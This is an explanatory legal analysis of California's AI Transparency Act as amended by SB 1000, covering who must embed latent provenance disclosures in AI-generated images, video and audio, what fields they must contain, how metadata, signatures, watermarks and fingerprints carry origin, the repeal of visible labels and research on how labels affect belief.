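# Latent disclosures and provenance data under California SB 1000

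## The California law and the ways a file can carry its origin

The California AI Transparency Act (the Act) requires makers of generative AI systems that are open to the public in California to place a hidden record of origin in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. A generative AI system is software that produces new text, images, video or audio resembling the material it learned from. Machines can read the hidden record, called a latent disclosure, but people viewing or listening to the file do not notice it. Makers must also give the public a free tool for checking files. The Act begins at section 22757 of California's Business and Professions Code, and its present wording dates from 30 September 2026, when SB 1000 rewrote most of it.

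*SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the state's plan in three steps: label all AI output "fake", label a good share of real recordings "real", and show the labels prominently online. The word "fake" is imprecise, because a latent disclosure records which system made or changed a file and when. It doesn't indicate whether the picture misleads anyone, so an AI-made diagram of the heart gets the same kind of record as an AI-made photograph of a riot.

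### From SB 942 to SB 1000

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2024), created the duties, but only for makers of systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. They had to embed the latent disclosure, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide what the bill called an AI detection tool. The act set 1 January 2026 as the starting date.

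The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved that date to 2 August 2026, before any company had to meet it, and extended the law to other kinds of business. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote the bill, and the governor approved it on 13 October 2025. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms (social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users) must look for provenance data and show it to users. From the same day, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to place disclosures. The rules for makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders start on 1 January 2028 and apply to devices they first produce for sale in the state from that date on.

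California chose the August date to start at the same time as the European Union, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. The statutory date was Sunday 2 August, so the title of the announcement from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), is wrong by one day.

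By then Becker was already trying to change the law. AB 853 required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed widely adopted specifications, but SB 942 let AI makers use any format. A company could therefore have complied with SB 942 by using a mark that no platform had to look for. Becker also argued that the leading techniques had changed and that the 2024 wording no longer described them accurately.

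The news organisation CalMatters keeps a public record of SB 1000's text and votes. Becker introduced the bill on 9 February 2026, and the Senate passed it 33 to 1 on 19 May. It was last amended on 21 August. The Assembly passed it 72 to 0 on 25 August, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes two days later, and the governor signed it on 30 September. SB 1000 was an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote, so it took effect immediately instead of on the following 1 January. Committee staff had expected it to repair the Act before the Act took effect in August, but the older wording was in force for 59 days. CalMatters also records that a companion bill on the duties of platforms, AB 2713, became law on the same day as SB 1000.

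Although the votes were lopsided, there was one real disagreement, over visible labels. SB 1000 deleted the duty to offer them. Becker's reason was that visible labels teach people to treat everything without one as authentic. Senate staff added that such labels are easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, said offenders reportedly mark real child-abuse material as AI-generated so that investigators will turn to other files first. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for an ordinary person to learn where a picture came from, and noted that Washington State had just adopted a similar law that kept the visible option.

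Becker's argument is weaker than it looks, because once platforms start showing users what the hidden records contain, a picture with no record will invite the same false inference as a picture with no label. The point about forgery is stronger, since a cryptographic record is much harder to counterfeit than a printed caption. The drawback of hidden records is that viewers who don't run a checking tool will usually not see them until the platform duties begin in January 2027.

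### Who must comply

The Act places these duties on a "covered provider", meaning anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible within California. Because the one-million-user threshold is gone, a student who puts a home-made image generator on a public website with forty visitors is a covered provider, just as Google is. The definition depends on where people can reach the system, so a company with no office in the state can fall under it. An advertising agency that makes pictures with somebody else's generator is not covered, because it did not produce the generator.

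The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026) explains that the Legislature made the change to reach people who download and modify open-source systems, few of whom would ever have a million users. Becker also argued that adding provenance data costs little compared with developing a model. That is plausible for a company that has spent millions on training, but less so for a hobbyist who adapts a downloaded model in an afternoon and must then also provide a public checking tool. SB 1000 does make the tool requirement easier to meet, since a provider may now send users to a suitable tool that someone else runs.

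The Act does not define "publicly accessible", so the term's scope is unclear. A generator that a firm runs only for its own staff seems to fall outside it, while one that any business can sign up for on a website probably falls inside. A system sold under individually negotiated contracts is harder to place. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, asked for a clear exemption for business-to-business uses, but the final text does not include one.

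Two exemptions remain. The older one, for entertainment, used to cover services providing exclusively "non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences". The March 2026 version of SB 1000 would have exempted only video games that could not produce images a reasonable person could confuse with reality. In June, after talks with the industry, Becker restored the old wording. The August version narrowed the exemption again, and it now covers only services that provide exclusively video games not generated by users. Morrison Foerster, in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), advised clients that businesses the Act did not previously cover may now have to comply.

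The narrower exemption probably changes little for most film studios. A studio that uses an in-house AI system for visual effects has not opened that system to the public, so it never needed the exemption. But a streaming service that generates new video of an AI character while viewers talk to the character can no longer argue that it is exempt because it offers an "interactive experience".

The other exemption is new and lasts until 1 January 2029. It covers any system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology", meaning technology that maintains or improves what people with disabilities can do. Disability Rights California, an advocacy organisation, had written to the Assembly committee in June about people with conditions such as ALS (a disease that gradually takes away speech) who talk through AI voices. A record marking such a voice as AI output would misdescribe the person's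 own words as synthetic and could reveal their disability to strangers. The organisation wanted an exemption for audio tools. Becker feared that bad actors would exploit one, and at first proposed only that the latent disclosure should state whether a system was assistive. The final text exempts assistive systems until 2029 and requires the extra statement in the disclosure from then on.

### Penalties and enforcement

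The penalty is $5,000 per violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it, and if they win, the violator also pays their legal costs. The penalty provision gives private individuals no right to sue. For covered providers, large platforms and camera makers, each day in violation counts separately, so a provider that omits the disclosure faces $150,000 after thirty days and about $1.8 million after a year. It is unclear whether a court could also count each unmarked image as a separate violation, though the daily rule suggests that it could not. These sums are small for the largest AI companies but would ruin a hobbyist.

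A provider that falsely presents its system as assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, with each day again counting separately. That penalty expires on 1 January 2029. The ban on false claims continues after that date, but the ordinary $5,000 penalty expressly excludes breaches of it, so a false claim in a company's advertising would carry no penalty under the Act from 2029 unless the Legislature amends it. A false statement inside the latent disclosure might still be punishable as a defective disclosure.

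SB 1000 also ends lawsuits filed before 30 September if the conduct they complain of is lawful under the revised Act. If a city attorney had sued a company in August for failing to offer a visible label, the case would have to end. A suit over a missing latent disclosure could continue if the new rules still require one for the files in question. The provision leaves open what happens if someone sues in November over an omission in August that has since become lawful.

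No enforcement action under the Act or court challenge to it was publicly known by early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's recent actions involving AI companies have been on other grounds. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, and his office mentioned in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. On 15 November he announced a cybersecurity lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, in the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Legislative analysts had not expected a large enforcement effort. The Assembly's estimate for the Department of Justice was "potential minor costs".

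Litigation over other California statutes could affect the Act. The AI company xAI is challenging a law that requires developers to disclose what went into training their models. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend that law and that California has asked the federal appeals court for the western states to uphold the refusal. A ruling on how far a state may compel an AI company to disclose facts would also matter for the Act, though disclosing a file's origin reveals much less than disclosing a training set. Legal challenges have also blocked two of the state's 2024 laws on election deepfakes. Unlike the Act, those laws restricted what people could distribute or what platforms could leave up.

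WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) contrasts the governor's September signings with a meeting in Washington at which heads of AI companies endorsed President Trump's preference for industry self-regulation. This is a political signal about federal pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, but it does not itself displace the Act. The Act would lose its force only if a federal law or rule overrode it, or a court decided that one did.

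### Four carriers of origin information

Suppose someone asks a public image generator for a photograph of a flooded underpass and downloads the result as flood.jpg. There are four main ways to connect that file with the system that made it.

The simplest way for a file to carry its origin is ordinary metadata, which the Act defines as "structural or descriptive information about data". In flood.jpg, a few text fields stored alongside the pixels give the generator's name, its version and the time. Anyone with a free editing program can replace the generator's name with a camera's, and nothing in the file will show the change. A screenshot doesn't keep these fields, because the phone writes a new file from what is on the screen and adds its own metadata.

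Signed metadata adds a digital signature, in the Act's words a "cryptography-based method that identifies the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. The generator's software first runs the pixels and the text fields through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short number and gives a completely different number if even one bit changes. It then combines the hash with a secret key that only the company holds:

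signature = Sign(secret key, Hash(pixels, fields))

To check flood.jpg, a program recomputes the hash from the file and uses the company's published key to test whether the signature matches. The test fails if someone has altered a field or pixel that the hash covers. A successful test shows that the holder of the key vouched for these fields together with these pixels, but not that the fields are true. Anyone can still delete the whole record and keep the image, and taking a screenshot removes signed metadata just as it removes unsigned metadata. Content Credentials, which follow the specification of an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), use signatures of this kind.

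A watermark, as the term is used here, is an invisible signal in the picture itself rather than a visible logo. The generator shifts the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. The pattern can encode a payload, a short string of bits such as an identification number that leads to a fuller record on a website. A screenshot copies the pixels on the screen, so a well-made watermark usually survives it, though resizing and compression weaken the signal. Screenshots can remove fragile watermarks, but staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection were too sweeping when they wrote that common screenshot tools strip watermarks relatively easily.

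With fingerprinting, the company computes a short code from the picture's broad features, such as the arrangement of light and dark areas, and leaves the file itself unchanged. It stores the code in a database with a record of what made the picture and when. Someone who later finds a copy computes its code the same way and searches for the nearest match. With a 64-bit code, a resized copy of flood.jpg might differ from the original in three bits, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about 32. The operator has to choose a cut-off between the two, and a higher cut-off finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. A screenshot has nearly the same code as the original, so the search still works as long as the company keeps the database running.

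Fingerprints and hashes are both short numbers computed from a file, but a hash must change when anything in the file changes, while a fingerprint must stay almost the same if the picture still looks the same. The Act requires a provider to include the disclosure "in" the content, and computing a fingerprint adds nothing to the content. A fingerprint looks more like a way to recover a lost record than a substitute for one.

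All four methods depend on somebody recording the origin when the file is made. Ordinary AI detectors, which are trained on many real and synthetic pictures, instead estimate from a new picture's appearance how likely it is to be synthetic. They can be tried on unmarked files, but they cannot supply the time of creation or an identification number, and they make mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic pictures and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Given 1,000 pictures, 100 of them synthetic, it will flag 90 synthetic pictures and 45 real ones, so a third of the pictures it flags are real. SB 942 only required each provider to recognise the output of its own system, but its phrase "AI detection tool" suggested a detector of this sort. SB 1000 renamed it a "disclosure verification tool", which better describes its job of finding and reading a record that the provider put in the file.

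## What a latent disclosure must say

A verification tool can report only what the provider put into the file. Section 22757.3 of the Act lists what the provider must include. The table compares the wording the California Legislature passed in SB 942 with the wording in force since 30 September 2026, which CalMatters reproduces.

| Element | SB 942 | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | "The name of the covered provider" | Unchanged |
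| System | Its name and "version number" | Its name and "version information" |
| Time | "The time and date of the content's creation or alteration" | Unchanged |
| Identifier | "A unique identifier" | Unchanged |
| Role of the system | Nothing | "Whether the GenAI system created or altered the content" |
| Assistive purpose | Nothing | From 1 January 2029, whether the system is "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" |
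| Route | "Either directly or through a link to a permanent internet website" | Unchanged |
| Durability | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" | "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" |
| Tool | "Detectable by" the provider's AI detection tool | "Compatible with" the provider's disclosure verification tool |
| Standards | "Consistent with widely accepted industry standards" | "Compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards" |
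| Feasibility | A limit on two criteria: "technically feasible and reasonable" for the fields, "technically feasible" for durability | "To the extent it is technically feasible", for the whole duty |
| Meaning of "latent" | "Present but not manifest" | No definition |
| Visible disclosure | Provider must offer users the option | No duty |

A complete record today for flood.jpg, the AI-made picture of an underpass, might read: Example Labs; Imagemaker, December 2026 release; 5 December 2026, 14:03 UTC; file 7f3a91c2; created.

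### The fields

The first field gives the name of whoever produced the system. No required field identifies the person who typed the prompt, whose name will appear only if that person chose to add it. Senator Josh Becker's office announced in August that consumers could use the new information to learn, in many cases, who created a piece of content, but the required fields will lead them only to the maker of the software.

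SB 942 covered only systems with over a million users, so the provider was rarely an individual. Under SB 1000, a student whose home-made generator has forty visitors must also put a name in every picture. The Act does not specify whether a trade name or an online handle is enough. If only the student's legal name counts, that name is personal information, which a verification tool may not display unless the user concerned has consented after a specific notice. The student can presumably consent, but the naming requirement and the consent rule are awkward to apply together.

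The change from "version number" to "version information" helps providers that update an online system every week without giving it a public number, because they can now give a release date or a build label. But a provider could also argue that "Imagemaker 3" is version information for every release from 3.0 to 3.9, which would be little use to someone trying to trace a fault to one of them. Many chatbots rewrite the user's request and pass it to a separate image model, so it may be unclear which of the two is the system that created the picture, and naming both is safer.

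The Act does not specify a time zone for the time field. A picture made in Los Angeles at 11 p.m. on 31 December is dated 1 January in UTC, the international reference time, so a date without a time zone can be off by a day. The Act also does not specify what the identifier must be unique to. Another field already names the system, so the identifier most plausibly belongs to the individual file, and four variants made from one prompt would get four identifiers. A provider that logs the account behind each identifier can then trace a picture to a user, although outsiders cannot.

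In the first two versions of the bill, the fifth field had to state whether artificial intelligence generated or modified the content. The answer would always have been yes, because only AI output gets a record. The June amendments substituted the wording that is now law, which requires the record to state "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". This probably means the provider must choose between "created" and "altered", because courts try not to treat statutory words as redundant, and the field adds information only if the provider makes that choice. Someone could still read it as a yes-or-no question about both verbs together.

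On that reading, the record for flood.jpg must contain "created" if the system made the whole scene from a prompt. If a user uploads a real photograph of the underpass and has the system raise the water, the record must contain "altered", and a journalist who finds it knows that there is an original to look for. The field doesn't show how much changed, though, since replacing a grey sky and replacing a face both count as alterations. The hardest case is probably a user who uploads a pencil sketch and gets back a photorealistic street. The system altered the user's file in one sense, but nearly everything a viewer sees is new, so "created" seems more accurate.

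The sixth field, on assistive technology, starts in 2029. On a literal reading, every provider has to fill it in, so an ordinary image generator will have to embed a "no". Staff of the California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee had suggested postponing the field to give existing disclosure technologies time to adjust. If a person with ALS speaks through a synthetic voice, a listener who checks the recording and finds a "yes" learns that the words may well be the speaker's own, but also that the speaker probably has a disability. Disability Rights California had feared that the field would reveal this.

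### Direct disclosure or a link

A provider can convey the information "directly", by writing the fields into the file, or "through a link to a permanent internet website". The link matters most for carriers that can hold little data. The sample record for flood.jpg is about 100 characters, or 800 bits in ordinary text encoding. A 48-bit identifier can number 281 trillion files, and a web page for that number can hold the remaining fields. A watermark too small to hold the whole record might therefore still satisfy the Act.

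A web address plainly counts as a link, but it is less clear whether a bare number does. If the watermark holds only a number, someone has to know which company's database to search, and the provider would have to argue that the number and the verification tool together make up the link. That argument is reasonable if the tool finds the right page automatically, but weak if the user must first guess which company made the picture.

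Neither version of the Act defines a "permanent internet website", and a website lasts only as long as somebody renews the domain name and pays for the server. Suppose Example Labs closes in 2028. If it wrote the fields into flood.jpg in a standard format, other companies' software can still read them. If it embedded only a link, the page is gone, and although the address may still show the company's name, the other fields, including the version and time, are lost. A stranger could also buy the lapsed domain and publish false records for millions of old pictures, and visitors would have no easy way to notice unless the original records were signed.

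Whether Example Labs would have broken the law is debatable. The word "permanent" seems to support the reading that it would have, because if the site vanished after two years, the disclosure never met the criterion. One could also argue that a provider performs its duty when it makes the file, and the link worked then. Even under the first reading, a company that has dissolved cannot pay a penalty. The Act doesn't require a provider to deposit its records with an archive or arrange for a successor. A careful provider would write the fields into the file and use the link as a backup.

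A link also raises a privacy concern, because when someone opens it, the provider learns that somebody is examining that particular file. The Act restricts what providers may do with personal information from users of the verification tool, but it is uncertain whether the restriction protects a person who follows the link in an ordinary browser.

### The remaining criteria

Besides conveying the fields, a disclosure has to be durable, work with the provider's verification tool and follow recognised standards.

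SB 1000 added tampering to the durability criterion. Tampering can do more harm than removal because it leaves a picture with a false record, which a reader has no reason to suspect, rather than no record. For instance, someone could change "created" to "altered" or move the date back by a year. For metadata, the criterion can probably mean only that an edited record fails the signature check, since nothing physically prevents the edit. How well current methods resist removal is a separate question, and the answer is less encouraging.

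The change from "detectable by" to "compatible with" fits the new provision allowing providers to send users to somebody else's tool. The bill Becker introduced in February would have gone further, requiring a disclosure to be detectable by the provider's tool only if the disclosure did not follow industry standards. The enacted text requires both compatibility and adherence to standards. That serves Becker's aim of stopping providers from using private marks that no platform would look for, although how well it does so depends largely on which standards count as recognised.

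### Technical feasibility

SB 942 required providers, without exception, to include a latent disclosure that their own tool could detect and that was consistent with industry standards. The disclosure had to contain the information fields only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", and to resist removal only as far as was technically feasible. In the June amendments, Becker moved the feasibility clause to the front of the section, where it limits the entire duty, and deleted "and reasonable".

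This is arguably stricter because of the deleted words. Suppose a provider would have to spend $200,000 rebuilding its software before it could attach a time and an identifier to each file. Under SB 942, it could have conceded that the work was feasible but argued that the expense was unreasonable. Now cost alone would not excuse the provider, because something can be expensive and still technically feasible. Nor would inconvenience to users or a delay of half a second per image.

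One argument that the revision is looser rests on the new position of the clause. For example, a synthetic voice might speak over an ordinary telephone line, which carries only sound and so cannot carry metadata. The provider might also show that no available watermark survives the compression. In that case, SB 1000 may require no latent disclosure at all, whereas SB 942 still required some, however sparse.

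Both are right about different parts of the section. The rule on the fields has become stricter, and the exception for durability is essentially unchanged. A new exception applies to the basic duty to embed anything, compatibility with the tool and the use of standards. Morrison Foerster told clients that the duty to embed disclosures "to the extent technically feasible" remains unchanged, which is not quite accurate. The Assembly committee's staff described the amendment as a clarification, but they applied the clause only to the information fields in one place and to the disclosure requirements as a whole in another. The enacted sentence supports the broader description.

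A more consequential ambiguity is how the clause applies to the list of criteria. The better reading is that "to the extent" requires as much as is possible, so a provider that can embed all the fields but can't make them durable must still embed them. A provider might argue instead that it must include only a disclosure "that meets all of the following criteria", and so owes none if nobody can make a disclosure extraordinarily difficult to remove. That reading would let nearly every provider escape the duty whenever the technology was imperfect. The Legislature's findings in SB 1000 also describe provenance technology as "still developing" and call for information that is resilient to common transformations as far as is feasible over time, which suggests a standard that rises as the methods improve.

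Courts will probably have to settle two further questions that the Act leaves open. The first is whether the test is what the industry can do or what the individual provider can do. An industry test would hold a student to Google's methods, while an individual test would let a provider use its own incompetence as a defence. The second is whether a provider can rely on a difficulty it caused itself. For example, a company could deliver images in a format with no place for metadata and then argue that embedding metadata was impossible. A court would presumably ask whether the company could have used another format.

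### "Latent" without a definition

SB 942 defined "latent" as "present but not manifest", and "manifest" as "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person". SB 1000 deleted both definitions but kept the term "latent disclosure". The rules for cameras and phones that start in 2028 use the same term, so it is undefined there too. The committee analyses list the deletion without explaining it. Perhaps the drafters thought "manifest" no longer needed a definition once the visible option was gone, and deleted the definition of "latent" because it used that word.

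When a statute does not define a word, courts usually look to the word's ordinary meaning and the statute's history. "Latent" ordinarily means hidden, so the main cases have the same result as before. Metadata and invisible watermarks qualify, but a caption reading "Made by Imagemaker" does not, even if it contains every field. The findings also still contrast "manifest and latent" information, which suggests that the two are different.

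It is less clear whether a QR code in the corner of a picture is latent. Anyone can see the square, so under the old definition it was "easily perceived" and could not be latent. Under the ordinary meaning of "latent", a provider could argue that the information is hidden because no human can read the pattern without a phone, though others could object that the square itself is conspicuous. The old definition also required a latent disclosure to be "present", so its deletion removes one argument against a provider that stores the record only on its own server. But the Act still requires the disclosure to be "in" the content, which seems to rule out this approach unless the file at least contains a link.

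It would also be odd if a disclosure stopped being latent whenever software displayed it. From January 2027, large platforms must show users information drawn from these records, and people will then perceive it easily. "Latent" is best read as describing how the information is stored in the file, not how an app later presents it. Neither the old definition nor the new one makes this explicit.

### The case against visible labels

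SB 1000 removed providers' duty to offer users the option of a visible disclosure. The disclosure had to identify the content as AI-generated, be clear and conspicuous, suit the medium, and be as hard to remove as was technically feasible. Providers may still offer such disclosures.

The Legislature's findings give one argument for the repeal, and Becker's statement to the committees and the staff analyses supply two more. In the findings the argument runs roughly as follows:

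1. A file can carry a visible label and a hidden record that conflict.
2. People who receive conflicting information lose trust in provenance information and in the people or institutions shown in the content.
3. Ending the duty to offer visible labels will prevent such conflicts.

The first step is true, but under SB 942 the same provider would have produced both the label and the record, and they would normally have matched when the file left its system. Conflicts arise later, when someone crops out a label or adds a false one. The second step is plausible, but the findings cite no evidence for it. The third step is the weakest, because a person who wants to put a false caption on a picture needs no help from a provider. A conflict can even be useful, since a signed record showing that a camera took the picture is good evidence against a caption reading "AI-generated".

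Becker wrote that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic" and that labelled content is suspect, whether or not either inference is warranted. Both inferences can be wrong. A false picture may have no label because its maker declined the option, and a labelled picture may illustrate a true news story. But this supports repeal only if the errors labels cause outweigh the errors they prevent, and Becker offered no data to show that they do.

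The third argument, from staff of the California Senate's privacy committee, is that easily faked labels could confuse users. Anyone with a paint program can type "AI-generated" across a real photograph. As with the conflicts, though, repealing the option would not stop anyone from forging labels. The argument holds only if people would believe forged labels more readily when genuine ones were common, which may be true. But hidden marks can also make real images seem AI-generated. The Assembly's staff described how someone can feed a real image into a generator and get it back unchanged except for an added watermark.

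ForensicVB applied the forgery argument to police work. In its letter to the committees, it argued that a label reading "AI-generated", accurate or not, creates uncertainty at the start of an investigation, delays decisions about which cases come first, and draws officers away from urgent cases of child sexual abuse. The harm would be grave, since a child in a real recording may still be in danger. But ForensicVB named no source for its report that offenders deliberately mislabel real material, and the offenders it described were adding the labels themselves, which the repeal does nothing to stop. A rule against setting files aside because of a caption would help, together with hidden records that investigators can check. ForensicVB did favour such records, and that part of its argument is more persuasive.

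TechNet, a trade association, called visible labelling "unfeasible". Adding a caption to the corner of an image is easy, but a user can crop it out in seconds, so the complaint makes sense only against the requirement that the label be extraordinarily difficult to remove.

### CITED's objection and the Washington law

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) supported most of SB 1000 but wanted to keep the visible option. It argued that visible labels are easy for anyone to read and that their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people in the vast majority of cases. The second argument is also an empirical claim without data behind it.

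CITED also pointed to Washington State's HB 1170, which it said mirrored the California Act, including its visible disclosures. The version Washington enacted, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), does not require anyone to offer or display a visible label. An earlier House version did, in nearly the same words as SB 942, which probably explains CITED's error. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) records that in late February a committee removed the definitions of "latent" and "manifest", the detection tool and the detailed rules on latent disclosures. The governor signed the reduced bill on 24 March, almost three weeks before the California hearing for which committee staff quoted CITED's letter.

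Washington dropped visible labels before California did, so it is no precedent for keeping them. Its law takes effect on 1 February 2027 and applies only to providers with more than one million monthly users. They must include provenance data that lets a user assess whether their system created or materially altered an image, video or recording. The law does not list required fields, so a Washington record need not contain a time or a version. Providers need only do what is "commercially and technically reasonable", which gives them the defence of cost that California has just removed. A provider that uses a commonly supported technical standard, such as the C2PA specification, automatically satisfies Washington's rule on resistance to removal, a safe harbour that California does not offer. A company that embeds California's fields in a standard format will therefore usually satisfy Washington's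 law too, but a system designed for Washington may fall well short of California's requirements.

### How labels change belief

Experiments can test Becker's claim about inferences. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. All participants saw the same 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. Twelve pictures were AI-generated and twelve were human-made, and each group had six true claims and six false ones. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

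The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In the third group, the label was missing from two of every six AI pictures and wrongly appeared on two of every six human-made pictures. The table compares the control group with the other two groups combined. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if labels had no effect.

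| Post | Correct judgements when labels were in use | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI picture, false claim | More | below 0.001 |
| AI picture, true claim | Fewer | below 0.001 |
| Human-made picture, false claim | Fewer | 0.002 |
| Human-made picture, true claim | No clear change | 0.74 |

The first row is the benefit that supporters of labels hope for. The next two are Becker's two mistaken inferences. People doubted true claims because the picture had a label, and they believed more false claims when the picture was human-made. An old photograph with a false caption gains credibility in a feed where AI pictures have labels, even though it is correctly unlabeled.

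The effects were small. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not, a gain of about one judgement in 36. To measure the overall result, the researchers used a standard score for how well people separate true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims that a person believes, FA is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims at the same rate scores zero. The control group averaged 0.47 and the groups with labels averaged 0.41. Given how cautious the participants were overall, this corresponds roughly to a person going from believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones to believing 40% and 25%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The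 experiment gives fairly good evidence that labels shift belief in the ways Becker described, but only slight evidence that they leave people worse off on balance.

The study is also a limited guide to ordinary life. The researchers told participants to identify false claims, which probably made them more careful than someone casually scrolling. The researchers also wrote the captions for the true claims with AI pictures themselves, because fact-checking sites offered too few real examples.

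Other research has found similar effects on unlabelled content. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues found this year that labelling AI-generated content makes it seem less authentic and makes nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews an older finding that when only some items have a credibility warning for disputed content, people believe the others more, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. This suggests that a public information campaign would not easily solve the problem.

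The evidence that labels make people suspicious of labelled content is more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults rated a text as less accurate when it had an AI label, but that the label had few wider effects. In an American experiment with 1,601 people, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages about public policy were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Both studies concern text, which the Act does not require anyone to mark, so the experiment with pictures deserves more weight here.

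Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held discussions with 18 people before the survey, which give CITED some support. Most participants thought labels were useful despite their flaws. Very few mentioned metadata when asked how a platform might identify AI pictures, and several were surprised at how easily someone can remove it. People who don't know that a hidden record exists are unlikely to look for it.

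SB 942 required a label that the maker of a picture could decline, and none of these studies tested that kind of label. In the survey, participants who saw any labels saw them on at least two-thirds of the AI pictures. Under an optional scheme, people who wanted to deceive would have declined the label, so it would have appeared mostly on harmless pictures. This is a better argument for the repeal than any the Legislature gave. It also means that Californians lost little from the repeal, since an honest user can still say in a caption that a picture is AI-made.

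## Which content must carry a disclosure

The Act no longer requires providers to offer visible labels, so the latent disclosure is the only mark it requires them to put in a file. The duty covers any image, video or audio content, or combination of these, that the provider's system "created or altered, except by minor modification". The provider's verification tool must recognise the same range of content.

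SB 942 required a latent disclosure only in "AI-generated" content "created by" the system, while its option for a visible disclosure covered content "created or altered". A company whose tool put a new face on a real photograph could have cited this difference to argue that it owed no latent disclosure. But the required fields included the time of the content's "creation or alteration", which weakened that argument. The June amendments to SB 1000 resolved the question by adding "or altered" to the latent disclosure duty and deleting "AI-generated", as the versions reproduced by CalMatters show.

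The word "altered" sets no minimum degree of alteration. By contrast, the duty that AB 853 created for large platforms concerns data showing that AI "generated or substantially altered" the content, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). That wording suggests the Legislature could have included a threshold here if it had wanted one.

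### Text

The definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text, but the duties apply only to images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out. LexBlog notes that legislators removed the word "text" from the operative provisions but left it in the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) observes that it is far less clear how to watermark text than images and video, which is one reason to leave text out.

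If a chatbot writes a speech, its provider doesn't have to include a disclosure, but if the chatbot then reads the speech aloud in a synthetic voice, the recording needs one. An AI-made poster that contains only words also needs one, because the file is an image. SVG drawings are harder to classify, because an SVG file is code that a browser turns into a picture, and a text-only chatbot can write one. The duty probably applies to them, since the user asked for a picture and sees one, and the format has room for metadata, but the provider could argue that the file is text.

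The maker of a chatbot that produces only text is still a covered provider, and every covered provider must offer a verification tool for images, video and audio. Read literally, the Act requires the company to run or link to a tool that would return a negative result for every file. A court would probably avoid that outcome, but the Act contains no exemption for text-only systems.

### The eight minor modifications

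The Act defines a minor modification as any of these alterations:

1. "A change to brightness, contrast, or color"
2. "Sharpening" (making edges crisper)
3. "Saturating" (making colours more vivid)
4. "File resizing"
5. "Scaling"
6. "Cropping"
7. "File format conversions" (saving a PNG as a JPEG, for example)
8. "Denoising and removal of background noise in audio"

The February and March versions of the bill had a ninth item, "resampling", and two of the others read "resizing" and "format conversions". On 9 June Becker removed "resampling" and added the word "file" to the other two. Resampling means computing a new set of pixels or sound samples from the old set, which a program has to do whenever it enlarges a picture. The Assembly committee's analysis gives the shorter list without explaining the change. The drafters may have feared that the term would exempt tools that generate new pixels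 or thought that it duplicated "scaling".

The list is exhaustive because the Act defines the term with the word "means." A generative system that straightens a tilted horizon, removes red-eye or blurs a bystander's face must add a disclosure because these edits, though small, are not on the list.

The exception matters only when a generative system does the editing, as when a user asks a chatbot to crop flood.jpg. If someone crops the picture in an ordinary photo program, no covered provider's AI system has altered it, so this duty doesn't arise.

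CITED, the advocacy group that wanted to keep visible labels, broadly supported an exception but asked in April for more specific descriptions of the editing techniques "to avoid ambiguity". The June amendments did little to meet that request. "File resizing" could mean changing a picture's dimensions, in which case "scaling" repeats it, or compressing the file to fewer bytes. In the last item, it is unclear whether "in audio" also limits "denoising". If it does, a generative tool that removes the grain from a night photograph must add a disclosure; otherwise, the tool is exempt.

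The first item, "a change to brightness, contrast, or color", is the most problematic. A digital image is a grid of brightness and colour values, so read literally, the item covers every edit that keeps the grid the same size, including one that replaces a face. The duty would then hardly ever apply to altered pictures, so the item needs some limit. The most natural limit is that it covers only edits that change how existing shapes look without changing the shapes themselves.

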